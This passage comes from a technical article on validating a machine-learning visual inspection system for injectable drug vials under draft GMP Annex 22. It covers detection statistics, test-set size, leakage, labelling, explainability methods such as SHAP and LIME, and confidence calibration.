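Precision also depends on how common defects are. If p is the share of vials that are defective, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then

precision = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

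With sensitivity and specificity both at 99%, precision is 92% on a test kit in which 10% of the vials are defective. It drops to 50% on the vial company's line, where about 1% are defective, and would be 9% if only 0.1% were. Precision measured on a test kit is therefore a poor guide to precision in production unless someone recalculates it for the production defect rate. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better, provided that the defects and the good vials in the kit resemble those on the line.

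### What each error costs

The ten defective vials that the model accepts can reach patients, and how much that matters depends on the defect. Mahler and colleagues score the severity of most defects from 1 to 5, but give 51 to any that might compromise sterility, so a crack always counts as critical, however rare or easy to see. Particles matter commercially as well as medically, because unexpected visible particles are among the most common reasons for FDA recalls and warning letters, according to *Filling the Pharmacopeial Gaps of Visual Inspection* (Narhi, Bou-Assaf and colleagues, 2021).

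The 9,990 good vials are mainly a financial loss, about €200,000 at an illustrative €20 each. The company may not be able to recover them. Narhi and colleagues mention that people sometimes re-inspect units that a machine has rejected, but Posset and colleagues advise against it. They do accept a "grey channel" for vials with an unclear result, such as those with bubbles, which staff can re-inspect once the bubbles have gone.

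False rejects can also hide a fault in the process. If the number of defective vials doubled to 2,000, a supervisor watching total rejects would see a rise of only 9%, from 10,980 to 11,960.

A lower threshold catches more defects but usually also rejects more good vials. Suppose lowering the threshold raised sensitivity from 99% to 99.5% and cut specificity from 99% to 98%. The model would catch five more defective vials per million and reject another 9,990 good ones, or about 2,000 for each extra defect. That may be worth it for cracks but hardly for scratches. Since the vial model gives one score for cracks and particles together, the company cannot lower the threshold for cracks alone.

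A company can sometimes reduce false rejects without changing the threshold. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) reports a test on manufactured components in which the model's detections led to 576 false rejects per 1,000 good parts. The researchers then defined defects more exactly by turning the factory's written acceptance criteria into rules for interpreting those detections. This change alone cut false rejects to 109 per 1,000, and the system still caught all 104 defective parts. The test was small, and the parts were not vials.

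### No decrease

Under clause 4.2 of the draft, a process expert is responsible for the acceptance criteria, and the company must approve them before the test. Otherwise the company could see that the model had found 83% of glass particles and then set the criterion at 80%.

Clause 4.3, headed "No decrease", requires the acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, so the company has to know how well that process performs. ISPE objected that AI may change a process so much that no direct comparison is possible, and suggested comparing the model with the procedure or test it replaces. The objection is fair for a new product that nobody has inspected by hand, but it doesn't apply to the vial company, whose inspectors have been sorting the same vials for years.

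A criterion can satisfy the rule and still be inadequate. If inspectors find only half of the defects of a certain type, a model that also finds half would comply.

### How to measure human inspectors

The usual method goes back to Knapp and Kushner (1980), in *Generalized Methodology For Evaluation of Parenteral Inspection Procedures*. Inspectors judge the same vials many times, because whether a person sees a particle is partly a matter of chance. A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how the drug maker LEO Pharma applied the method to particles at a French site:

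1. The team assembled a kit in which 10% of the units contained a particle. The particles were of known types, such as glass, steel and fibres, and of several sizes.
2. Five inspectors examined the kit ten times each, which gave 50 verdicts per unit.
3. The share of "reject" verdicts was the unit's probability of detection. Units at 70% or above formed the reject zone, those from 30% up to 70% the grey zone, and the rest the acceptance zone.
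4. The average probability in the reject zone became the human benchmark.
5. The machine inspected the kit 50 times. It passed if its average on those same reject-zone units was at least as high as the benchmark.

The team also checked the machine's images to make sure it had rejected units because of particles and not bubbles. The first tests left about 4,000 image sequences to review.

The next table applies the pass rule to five hypothetical vials, each containing one particle.

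| Vial | Inspectors detect | Zone | Machine detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | Reject | 100% |
| B | 84% | Reject | 98% |
| C | 72% | Reject | 60% |
| D | 50% | Grey | 0% |
| E | 8% | Acceptance | 0% |

The inspectors average 84% on vials A, B and C, and the machine averages 86%, so the machine passes. But it does worse than the inspectors on C, and it never finds the particle in D, which they find half the time. The rule also doesn't cover good vials, so a machine that rejected every vial would score 100%.

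The company therefore needs a separate limit on false rejects, based on how often its inspectors reject good vials. Das (2020), in *Evaluation of Visual Inspection in Parenteral Products*, describes a scenario in which three inspectors each judge 100 vials three times. They reject good vials in 33 of 720 judgments (4.6%) and accept defective ones in 5 of 180 (2.8%). Posset and colleagues suggest a limit of 5% to 10% on false rejects when a company qualifies an inspector.

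Veillon, Shabushnig and colleagues, most of whom work for drug makers or equipment suppliers, argue in *Applying Machine Learning to the Visual Inspection of Filled Injectable Drug Products* (2023) that companies can qualify a trained model with their existing methods if they freeze the model first. Comparing a machine with human inspectors works however the machine reaches its decisions, but a kit of known particles covers only part of the input sample space that the draft annex describes.

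The vial company would have to test its own inspectors on its own vials rather than rely on published detection rates. Narhi and colleagues cite studies in which people found fewer than 5% of particles under 50 micrometres, 70% of those between 50 and 100, and over 95% of most above 200. Most of these studies used polystyrene beads, which are easier to see than most real particles. Fierce Pharma's *Particle detection pits man against machine* gives figures from John Shabushnig, then at Pfizer, for a 10 mL vial of clear liquid. His rates are almost the same at 50 and 200 micrometres, but only 40% for particles of up to 100.

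### A better average with a worse subgroup

Suppose it does so with 1,000 defective vials and then runs the same vials past the model. These results are illustrative too.

| Defect | Vials | Inspectors find | Model finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks | 50 | 49 (98%) | 50 (100%) |
| Glass particles | 100 | 90 (90%) | 80 (80%) |
| Other particles | 850 | 781 (92%) | 840 (99%) |
| All defects | 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 970 (97%) |

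The model beats the inspectors by five percentage points overall but misses twice as many vials containing glass. Glass makes up only a tenth of the defects, so the gain on other particles outweighs the loss in the overall figure.

The company could argue that patients are better off with the model, since it misses 30 defective vials and the inspectors miss 80. The draft allows different criteria for different subgroups but does not specify whether "no decrease" applies to each one. Posset and colleagues would compare the model with inspectors for each category of defect. That seems the safer reading, because catching more fibres in other vials does not help a patient who receives glass.

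Even then, the result depends on how the company defines the categories. If it put all particles into one category, the model would find 97% of them, compared with 92% for the inspectors, and would pass. The process expert should therefore decide, before anyone sees the model's results, whether glass needs its own category.

For this line, the criteria might require the model to find at least 98% of cracks, 90% of glass particles and 92% of other particles, and to reject no larger a share of good vials than the inspectors do. The model in the table would fail the glass criterion. The 98% figure for cracks comes from only 50 vials, so the company would also need enough vials in each subgroup to trust the percentages.

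## Choosing test data and running the acceptance test

In the comparison with the inspectors, the model found all 50 cracked vials. A model that misses one crack in 20 would also find all 50 about 8% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the model meets a 98% criterion. Sections 5 to 7 of the draft Annex 22 cover which vials to use in the formal test, who may see them beforehand, and what to do if the model fails. Clause 5.2 requires the test set and each subgroup to be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence". PIC/S specifies neither a confidence level nor a number of vials, so the company has to choose both and be ready to justify them.

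### How many defective vials

If a model detects a share p of cracked vials, the chance that it catches n of them without a miss is pⁿ. The company wants a model that does no better than the required rate to have at most a 5% chance of passing. It therefore sets pⁿ equal to 0.05, with p as the required rate, and solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

For a required detection rate of 99%, the number of cracks needed in the test is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299. If the model catches all 299, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the model detects at least 99% of cracks.

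The company can also allow one miss if it decides this before the test. The chance of exactly one miss is n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹, and the company needs the smallest n for which pⁿ + n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹ is 5% or less.

| Detection rate to show | Defective vials, no misses | Defective vials, one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 98% | 149 | 236 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

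If no misses are allowed, the test would need 149 cracked vials, 29 vials with glass particles and 36 with other particles to meet the criteria in the previous section. Assuming for illustration that the line produces about ten cracked vials per batch, the company would need 15 batches to collect 149. Showing a 99% detection rate for cracked vials would take 30 batches, and showing 99.9% would take 300.

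These numbers apply to each subgroup separately. If the defect library has twelve types and the company wants to show 99% detection for each, it needs 12 × 299 = 3,588 defective vials. With only 299 in total, it would have about 25 of each type, and detecting all 25 would show only that the detection rate for that type is at least about 89%.

The kit also needs good vials so that the company can measure false rejects. *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Visual Inspection* (Gassenbauer, 2025) reports that defective units make up 10% to 20% of a typical qualification kit. At that ratio, a kit with 3,588 defective vials would contain about 18,000 to 36,000 vials. A static model classifies each vial independently, so the company could test it on a kit with a higher share of defects. If the same kit provides the human benchmark, the higher share could affect the result,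 because inspectors may look harder when half the vials are defective.

The formula assumes that the vials are independent random draws from the defective vials the model will inspect. The company therefore cannot count 299 photographs of one cracked vial as 299 vials. Vials all cracked by one misaligned gripper on one afternoon are not much better, because a model that detects one of those cracks will probably detect the rest.

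### A good model can fail

A zero-miss test is good at rejecting bad models, but it also rejects many good ones. Suppose the vial model's true detection rate for cracks is 99.5%, so it misses half as many as a 99% requirement permits. Its chance of catching all 299 is 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%, so it would fail the test nearly four times out of five.

Allowing one miss in 473 cracked vials raises a 99.5% model's chance of passing to about 32%. Allowing up to ten misses in 1,700 raises it to about 76%, and a 99% model still passes less than 5% of the time. The company would need to collect cracked vials from 170 batches to run this larger test.

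Testing many subgroups makes the problem worse. A model that detects 99.9% of every defect type has a 74% chance of passing one zero-miss test on 299 vials, but only a 3% chance of passing twelve such tests. A company that demands 99% for every type is therefore likely to reject an excellent model. It would do better to reserve the strictest criterion for defects such as cracks and set lower criteria for defects that do less harm when missed, but never below its inspectors' detection rate.

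### Selecting and labelling the vials

Under clause 5.1, the test data must represent the whole input sample space, include every subgroup, and cover both common and rare variations. A plain random sample would be representative, but the company would have to draw about 600,000 vials from production to get 299 with cracks. The clause therefore also calls for stratified data, which means fixing the number of vials from each subgroup in advance.

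Within a subgroup, the company still has to avoid picking only the easy cases. It could take every cracked vial found in 30 consecutive batches rather than the clearest examples from the defect library. That sample would still leave out any cracks that inspectors missed. If they overlook hairline cracks near the base, the test set won't include those vials, and the model's score will be too high.

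ISPE objected that inspectors might read the draft's phrase "full sample space" as a demand to test every possible input. It proposed "the full range of the intended use" instead, with relevant common, rare and edge cases. A company can meet that requirement, and its test data would still have to include rubber fragments and cracks in the base.

PIC/S also calls for a process for checking labels that gives "a very high degree of correctness", for example by using several independent experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. If 1% of the vials labelled "cracked" are actually sound, then by the sample size formula a set of 299 has a 95% chance of containing at least one mislabelled vial. A perfect model would accept that vial and therefore fail the test.

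Wrong labels in the test set can also hide a model's faults. ISPE's *Vision Inspection Using Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence* describes a project on freeze-dried vials in which people had labelled 2,500 of the training images. The other 17,300 were labelled with the results of the existing inspection machine, which often ejected good vials. The network learned to reject good vials too. When the team tested the first version on 37 new images of good vials that the machine had wrongly ejected, it recognized only eight as good. If the team had also used the machine's results to label its test set, a model that copied all the machine's mistakes would have scored 100%.

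A second expert will miss many of the same cracks as the first, because faint cracks are hard for both to see. If each misses 10% of cracks, both would miss only 1% if their misses were unrelated, but the actual share will be higher. For difficult vials, the company could photograph each vial before opening it and filtering the liquid, which settles whether there was a particle but destroys the vial.

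The draft also requires a company to specify in advance any processing of the data between collection and the test, and to explain why it matches real use. If staff brightened the test photographs but the line did not brighten its own, the test would measure a different system. The company must also document and justify any exclusions. It may be tempted to exclude blurred photographs, because the model is likely to get them wrong. In the vial company's intended use, blurred photographs go to a person, so the company can leave them out of the model's score. But the line's own blur check must select them, not a developer who has seen the results.

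### When real defects are scarce

*Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) lists limited defect data among the main obstacles to inspecting medical devices automatically. If the vial company has twelve vials with rubber fragments and the model catches all of them, the test shows with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is at least 78%.

One response is to use fewer defective samples for training. Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*, trained a model only on good products. The model learned to redraw photographs of normal vials, and the system rejected any vial whose photograph differed too much from the redrawn version. They needed some defective samples to set the rejection threshold, but could keep the rest for testing.

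The company can also make defective vials on purpose. A technician can put a fragment of stopper into a good vial, seal it and run it past the camera. Manufacturers have long built inspection kits this way, and Jambon and colleagues used vials containing glass particles of 224 or 600 micrometres, stopper fragments or fibres. The label is certain even if no inspector can see the particle. But a crack made with a tool may look different from one made by two vials colliding, so the company should compare artificial defects with the real ones it has and report the results separately. If the model finds all the artificial cracks but misses two of the 20 real ones, the artificial ones are too easy to detect.

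In clause 5.6 of its draft, PIC/S advises against generating test data or labels, for example with generative AI, and wants any exception to be "fully justified". A photograph of a real vial with a planted fragment is arguably not generated data, because the line's camera took it. The draft does not settle whether it counts, so the company should write down its reasons.

Synthetic images are harder to defend. Suppose the company trains an image generator on its twelve rubber fragments, produces 299 pictures, and the model rejects all of them. The formula would give 99%, but the pictures are variations on twelve fragments and contain no information about a thirteenth that looks different. The generator may also leave faint traces in its pictures, and the model might react to those traces instead of the rubber. If the generator learned from photographs in the training set, the test would also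 not be independent of the training data.

The company could still use altered images as a stress test, darkening real photographs step by step to find the lamp setting at which the model starts to miss cracks, without counting the results towards its acceptance criteria. Clause 5.6 does not restrict synthetic images in training, though they may not help much. In *Automated Visual Inspection of Lyophilized Products via Deep Learning and Autoencoders*, Tran worked with a small, unbalanced set of images of freeze-dried products. According to Gassenbauer, simple ways of creating extra images from this set did not improve the models.

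If none of this yields enough vials, the company can narrow the model's intended use. It could list rubber fragments as a limitation and keep a human check for them until it has collected more vials.

### Keeping the test data from the developers

Section 6 of the draft covers leakage, which occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during development. A model that has seen the test vials may recognize them instead of detecting their defects. Its score is then too high, and reviewers cannot detect the problem from the score alone.

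Leakage can easily happen by accident when there are several photographs of the same vial. Suppose the company has 100 cracked vials and 20 photographs of each, taken as the vial spins. If a developer puts a random fifth of the 2,000 photographs into the test set, about 99 of the 100 vials will have photographs in both the training and test sets. The model can then learn that a particular mould mark goes with "reject" and score well on vials that were also in its training data.

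The numbers in real projects are more extreme. Ferrari and colleagues had 2,815,200 training images, but these came from only 782 strips of vials, with 3,600 images per strip. Splitting such images at random would put images of nearly every strip in both the training and test sets. Their final test used a separate kit of strips.

Clause 6.4 bars physical objects used in training from the final test "unless features are independent". PIC/S does not explain the exception. It might cover a vial whose cap appeared in training and whose base appears in the test, but a company can avoid relying on the exception by assigning each whole vial to either the training set or the test set.

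The company can create the test set by splitting the vials before training begins or by collecting test vials after training and tuning are complete. Collecting them afterwards is safer because the test photographs do not exist during training and tuning, so they cannot leak into either. It also tests the model on newer production. For cracks, however, it could add 30 batches to the schedule.

If the company splits the vials first, the developers must never have had access to the test data. The draft requires access controls, an audit trail that logs every access and change, and no copies elsewhere. These controls are partly meant to prevent unintentional bias. For example, a developer who notices that the test set contains many fibres stuck to the glass may collect more such fibres for training. The model then improves more on the test than on the production line.

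For the same reason, the draft bars staff who choose or label the test vials from training the same model. This could be difficult for the vial company if only two of its staff can reliably judge a faint crack, since it needs them for both the training and test sets. Where separation is impossible, the draft allows someone who may have seen the test data to work on training, but only alongside a colleague who has not seen it.

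The company must also record which data it used for testing, when and how many times, because every test result that developers see can influence what they do next. ISPE reports that the freeze-dried vial team added more varied training images after the first version's poor result, and that the next version recognized 24 of 37 wrongly ejected vials as good. If the first version was tested on the same 37 images, the second score was too high even though the model had never trained on them, because the first result had guided the changes. A version can also pass by chance. If a company tries ten versions that each detect exactly 99% of cracks, and their errors are unrelated, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass the 299-vial test. Reusing a test set for later retrained versions raises the same issue.

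ISPE accepts the principle of independence but thinks the details may be very hard to apply. In one comment, it proposed deleting everything in section 6 after the opening principle. In the next, it proposed a merged clause that kept the access controls, the audit trail and the ban on copies. The second proposal is better for patients, because under the first, a company could claim to follow the principle without being able to prove it. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for the 2026 workshop, lists no questions for experts about these clauses.

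Veillon and colleagues advise freezing the model and keeping existing qualification methods, which works only if the qualification kit was not used in development. Engineers may be used to adjusting a conventional machine on the same kit that later qualifies it, but for a trained model the company needs a second kit.

### Running the test

Before the test, the company approves a plan. Under clause 7.2, it contains:

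- a summary of the intended use
- the measures and acceptance criteria
- a reference to the test data
- a script with every step of the test
- a description of how to calculate the measures.

Published studies show why the last item is needed. Jambon and colleagues call a good vial rated "bad" a false negative, which is the reverse of the usual convention in defect detection. Mandal and colleagues report that GSK's model detected 99% of colonies with 0.6% false negatives, but these figures don't add up to 100%, as they would if both referred to the same colonies. If the plan is vague, two analysts could calculate different results from the same verdicts, and the company could then choose the one it preferred.

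The plan also has to fix the number of vials. Suppose the company tests 299, finds one miss, and adds 174 more so that it can use the rule that allows one miss in 473. Either rule alone would pass a 99% model about 5% of the time, but this combined procedure would pass it about 7.6% of the time.

During the test, staff run the frozen version of the model through the script and record every verdict. They then compare its test score with its training score. If the model found 99.8% of defects in training but 91% in the test, it has probably overfitted, meaning that it learned details of the training vials that do not carry over to new ones. Low scores on both suggest underfitting, where the model has not learned the task well enough.

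Suppose the acceptance criterion is no misses in 149 cracked vials, and the model accepts one with a crack in its base. Under clause 7.3, the company must document and investigate the failure. It would first check whether the lamp and camera were within their limits, and whether the vial was really cracked. Experts who re-examine the label should not know the model's result. They should also re-examine a sample of the other labels, because if they check only the vials that the model got wrong, every correction will raise its score.

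If the crack is real, the company could retrain the model and test it on new vials, or it could narrow the intended use so that another check covers the base. The draft could be stronger here. It says a company must have "fully justified" a failure to meet the criteria, which seems to let the company use a failed model if its explanation is good enough. Leaving out some of the test data requires the same justification.

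After the test, the company keeps the test records, the data, the access logs and, where relevant, the physical vials. An inspector who doubts a label can look at the vial. ISPE wanted to drop the specific references to the data and the objects, arguing that practice in this field is changing quickly.

### Published inspection studies

In a 2023 industry survey that Gassenbauer cites, about half of 172 sites still inspected by hand and 57% planned to move to automated machines. But there is little public evidence on the performance of trained models at this task. Gassenbauer notes that a review of 196 papers on deep learning for inspection in manufacturing and maintenance included none on injectable medicines, perhaps because companies publish little.

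Ferrari and colleagues ran one of the better documented tests, using a machine that inspected plastic strips of five vials, each containing 10 ml of liquid. The machine's manufacturer employs at least one of them. A client supplied 141 defective and 120 good strips. The machine inspected each strip ten times, and the result for a strip counted as correct if at least seven of the ten runs were right. By that rule, the system detected 96.8% of the defective strips and wrongly rejected 4.0% of the good ones.

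The study would meet several of the draft's requirements. The researchers set the thresholds on samples that were not in the final kit. They also tested with three photographs per run, the number the machine has time to process, although they had taken 16 for training. But they did not give detection rates for each type of defect, so the average could hide a weak subgroup. The client required the machine to do at least as well as its inspectors on the same kit, but the paper does not report the inspectors' score, so nobody else can check the "no decrease" rule.

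The seven-out-of-ten rule also makes the test more lenient than production. A strip that the system detects in seven runs out of ten counts as a success in the test, but on the line it passes the camera only once and has a 30% chance of going undetected. The effect was small here because the single-run detection rate was 96.9%.

Ferrari and colleagues gave no confidence intervals. The table shows the lower confidence limit for their result and for two other studies, calculated as if each defective unit were an independent draw. *High Precision Medicine Bottles Vision Online Inspection System and Classification* (2021) describes an older machine learning system that inspected 413,763 bottles, and its error rates imply that about 5,300 were defective. The third row covers the test on manufactured components in which rules for interpreting the model's detections reduced false rejects.

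| Study | Defective units | Missed | Detection rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari and colleagues | 141 | About 5 | 93% |
| *High Precision Medicine Bottles Vision Online Inspection System and Classification* | About 5,300 | 3 | 99.8% |
| *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* | 104 | 0 | 97% |

The components study reports 100% detection but provides weaker evidence than the bottle study, which had three misses. None of the three studies would support a claim of 99.9%. In the bottle study, the labels are a greater source of doubt than the sample size. One worker could inspect 46,081 bottles in eight hours, so checking every bottle in the study by eye would have taken nine shifts, and hidden cracks are hard for people to see.

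Some studies would fall well short of the draft's requirements. In *Automated particle inspection of continuously freeze-dried products using computer vision* (2024), researchers added particles of 50 micrometres to 1 millimetre to samples by hand. Their best model found 81.2% of the particles, and 88.9% of its detections were real. It beat human inspection by a large margin, so it might satisfy the "no decrease" rule, but all the defects were artificial. Gassenbauer also describes a 2019 study of freeze-dried products by Tsay and Li, who reported 85% to 90% accuracy. They measured this on validation data, so it would not count as an acceptance test under the draft.

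Most results from companies' own production lines are relative changes. The Medicine Maker's *Enhancing Sterile Drug Quality with AI Driven Inspection* reports that a model working with human experts cut false rejects by 84% at a Thermo Fisher site in Monza, Italy. According to SelectScience's *Syntegon validates first AI-equipped visual inspection system in production line*, a system at Amgen raised particle detection by 70% and cut false detections by 60%. A 70% rise in detection could be from 50% to 85%, or from 10% to 17%.

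The equipment maker VITRONIC gives an absolute figure, a false reject rate of 0.2% on one line, for a system that it qualified under GAMP 5 and that went live in April 2022. A machine can have a low false reject rate simply because it rejects very little, so the figure means little without the detection rate. A drug maker buying any of these systems would need the counts behind the percentages, because the draft requires it to review the supplier's test documentation itself.

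## Checking explanations and confidence scores

A model can pass the acceptance test for the wrong reason. Suppose technicians at the vial company keep cracked vials in trays with an orange mark on the rim, and photograph them in those trays for both training and testing. The mark appears in a corner of every picture of a cracked vial and in no other pictures, so the model may learn to reject pictures with an orange corner. It would then catch all 149 cracked vials in the test, even if the developers had never had access to those vials. The production line has no trays, so the model would accept many cracked vials there.

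This is known as a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. Test scores often fail to reveal it because test data tend to contain the same misleading pattern as the training data (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*).

In section 8 of the draft Annex 22, PIC/S asks that the system record which features of the test data contributed to each decision during testing. Where applicable, the company should use a technique such as SHAP or LIME, or a heat map, which colours the parts of a photograph by their importance. Before the company approves the test results, someone has to review whether those features are relevant and appropriate, in as much depth as the risk requires. The draft does not ask the company to check that the explanations themselves are right.

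### How SHAP and LIME work

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It starts from the model's average score and divides the difference between that and the score for one input among the input's features. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S ranges over every set of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the model's expected score when only the features in S are known. The formula gives the average change in this score when i is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time.

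Suppose a photograph of a cracked vial has two features, the crack and the tray mark, and the model gives these illustrative scores:

| Known features | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Crack only | 0.30 |
| Mark only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.94 |

If the crack comes first, it raises the score by 0.20 and the mark then raises it by 0.64. If the mark comes first, it raises the score by 0.70 and the crack then raises it by 0.14. The averages are 0.17 for the crack and 0.67 for the mark. Added to the starting 0.10, they give the full score of 0.94. A reviewer would see that the mark contributed about four times as much as the crack.

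Real photographs are harder because even 20 patches have over a million combinations, so the software has to estimate the values from a sample. It also has to "remove" a patch by replacing it, usually with content from other photographs. Lundberg and Lee point out that this shortcut assumes the features are independent. But the crack and the mark always appear together in the training set, so a picture with only one of them is unlike anything the model learned from.

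LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model around a single decision:

1. The software divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many copies with random patches greyed out and records the model's score for each copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It looks for a weighted sum of a few patches that reproduces those scores as closely as possible. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation.

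*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the explanation is an estimate with some uncertainty, because the copies are random. LIME also cannot express some faults. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, a property that does not come from any single patch. LIME would have the same difficulty if the technicians had photographed the cracked vials under a slightly warmer lamp.

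### Do the explanations match the model?

An explanation is faithful if the features it ranks highly are the ones the model's output depends on. A common test is to delete those features and see how much the output changes. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) applied this test to six models for tabular data. Deleting the top five features changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points for SHAP and 16.3 for LIME, compared with 4.7 for five random features.

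SHAP and LIME do worse when features are correlated. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored how well their rankings matched the models' behaviour, on a scale where random explanations get about 0 and perfect ones get 1. On housing data, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71. On wine data with 11 correlated chemical measurements, they scored 0.29 and 0.31. Neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, so the wine result is probably the better guide to how the methods perform on photographs. SHAP may also get the size of an effect roughly right but its direction wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested it on 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP's values had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with each feature's importance, but did not correlate significantly with whether the feature pushed the output up or down.

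Doubts about heat maps go back to 2018, when *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues) tested them by replacing the parameters of trained networks with random numbers. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change after this replacement. Maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same and looked much like the output of an edge detector, while plain gradients and GradCAM passed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result depends on the task. Guided BackProp passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label.

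A newer experiment closely resembles the tray mark case. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none. Networks trained on the first version used the clue, scoring 0.92 on similar pictures but 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was uninformative (0.5 is guessing on this measure).

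The researchers then made heat maps with five methods, including a version of SHAP for neural networks. All five gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, regardless of the network's training data. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while whether the watermark had been a clue or just noise in training explained only 2% to 3%. These methods highlight bright, sharp-edged things, so they would probably highlight an orange mark even if the model did not use it. The study did not include LIME, and its results apply to the methods' default settings.

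Heat maps can also miss a shortcut. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognize sheep by an artificial patch in the picture. It then misclassified a picture without the patch, and the heat map for that picture could not reveal the cause because there was no patch to highlight. The vial company would have the same problem if it made heat maps only for pictures from the line, which show no trays.

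People do not necessarily make up for these weaknesses. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, giving them one of three kinds of explanation or none. Participants who had not been warned about a possible shortcut did not clearly reject the faulty models, whichever kind of explanation they received. Among those who had been warned, only participants given concept-based explanations clearly rejected them. The study did not test SHAP or LIME. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts.

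Even when an explanation is perfectly faithful, a reviewer must still judge whether the features it identifies are relevant evidence. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays partly by using the markers that show left and right. The heat maps displayed those markers in the same way as cloudy patches in the lung. Recognizing which of the two is evidence of infection requires knowledge of X-rays, just as reviewing explanations from a vial inspection model requires knowledge of vials.

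### Why the check is still worth doing

An imperfect explanation can expose a gross fault. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, 10 of whom trusted the classifier. After the students saw LIME explanations for the same pictures, only 3 trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow as a possible clue, up from 12. This was an easy case, because the clue was large and obvious and nearly half the students had already suspected it.

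Explanations have also revealed an unplanned fault in product inspection. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined a simple model that scores photographs of products such as bottles, capsules and pills by their distance from pictures of defect-free ones. The model did well, with an F1 of 0.92, but the explanations showed that part of each score came from fine detail in the background. When the team switched to a better method of resizing the pictures, which smooths out such detail, the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%.

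The resizing experiment is the important step because it turned a suspicion into a measured error rate. If a heat map highlights the tray mark, the vial company can photograph 200 good vials in marked trays and count how many the model rejects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used a similar measure to sort their own models, calling a model faulty if adding the clue changed its answer in more than 85% of cases and normal if it did so in fewer than 10%. If the model rejects two of the 200 vials, the heat map was probably a false alarm. If it rejects 180, the company should discard the test result and take new photographs without trays.

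A set of heat maps that shows no shortcuts is much weaker evidence. The company should also look for shortcuts without using the maps, by asking how the defective and good vials differed in storage, handling and lighting. There may also be too many maps to review one by one, since a kit may contain thousands of vials. One automated tool groups similar maps so that a reviewer can look at a few from each group, but Delzer and Bender found that it performed poorly when the misleading feature was complex or when very few pictures lacked it.

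### Confidence scores and calibration

Under section 9 of the draft, the system should, where applicable, log a confidence score for each prediction during testing. The company must also set an appropriate threshold and should consider having the model return "undecided" when confidence is very low. "Confidence" here means the model's confidence in its prediction for one vial, which is unrelated to the statistical confidence of the whole test. An output of 0.93 from the vial model means 93% confidence in "reject", and an output of 0.04 means 96% confidence in "accept".

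These numbers are probabilities only if the model is calibrated, which means that of all verdicts with confidence c, a share c are right. The draft does not mention calibration. A company can check it by grouping the verdicts from a test, as in this illustrative example with 2,000 vials:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 100 | 65% | 60 (60%) |
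| 80% to 95% | 300 | 90% | 240 (80%) |
| Over 95% | 1,600 | 99% | 1,536 (96%) |

This model is overconfident in every group. In the last group, its average confidence of 99% implies 16 wrong verdicts, but 64 were wrong. Weighted by the number of verdicts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is (100 × 5 + 300 × 10 + 1,600 × 3) / 2,000, or about 4 percentage points.

Training tends to make a model overconfident. The loss for a defective vial, −ln f(x; θ), keeps falling as the score rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, even though the model already classified the vial correctly at 0.9. Once the model classifies nearly all the training vials correctly, the training algorithm can still lower the loss by making the scores more extreme.

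Like precision, calibration depends on how common defects are. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated on a kit in which half the vials are defective. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that the vial is defective. On the line, where 1% are defective, the odds before looking at the photograph are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The same score now means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

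The vial company can avoid much of this trouble by never treating the score as a probability. To choose a threshold, it only needs to count the errors on either side of each candidate value.

### What a higher threshold costs

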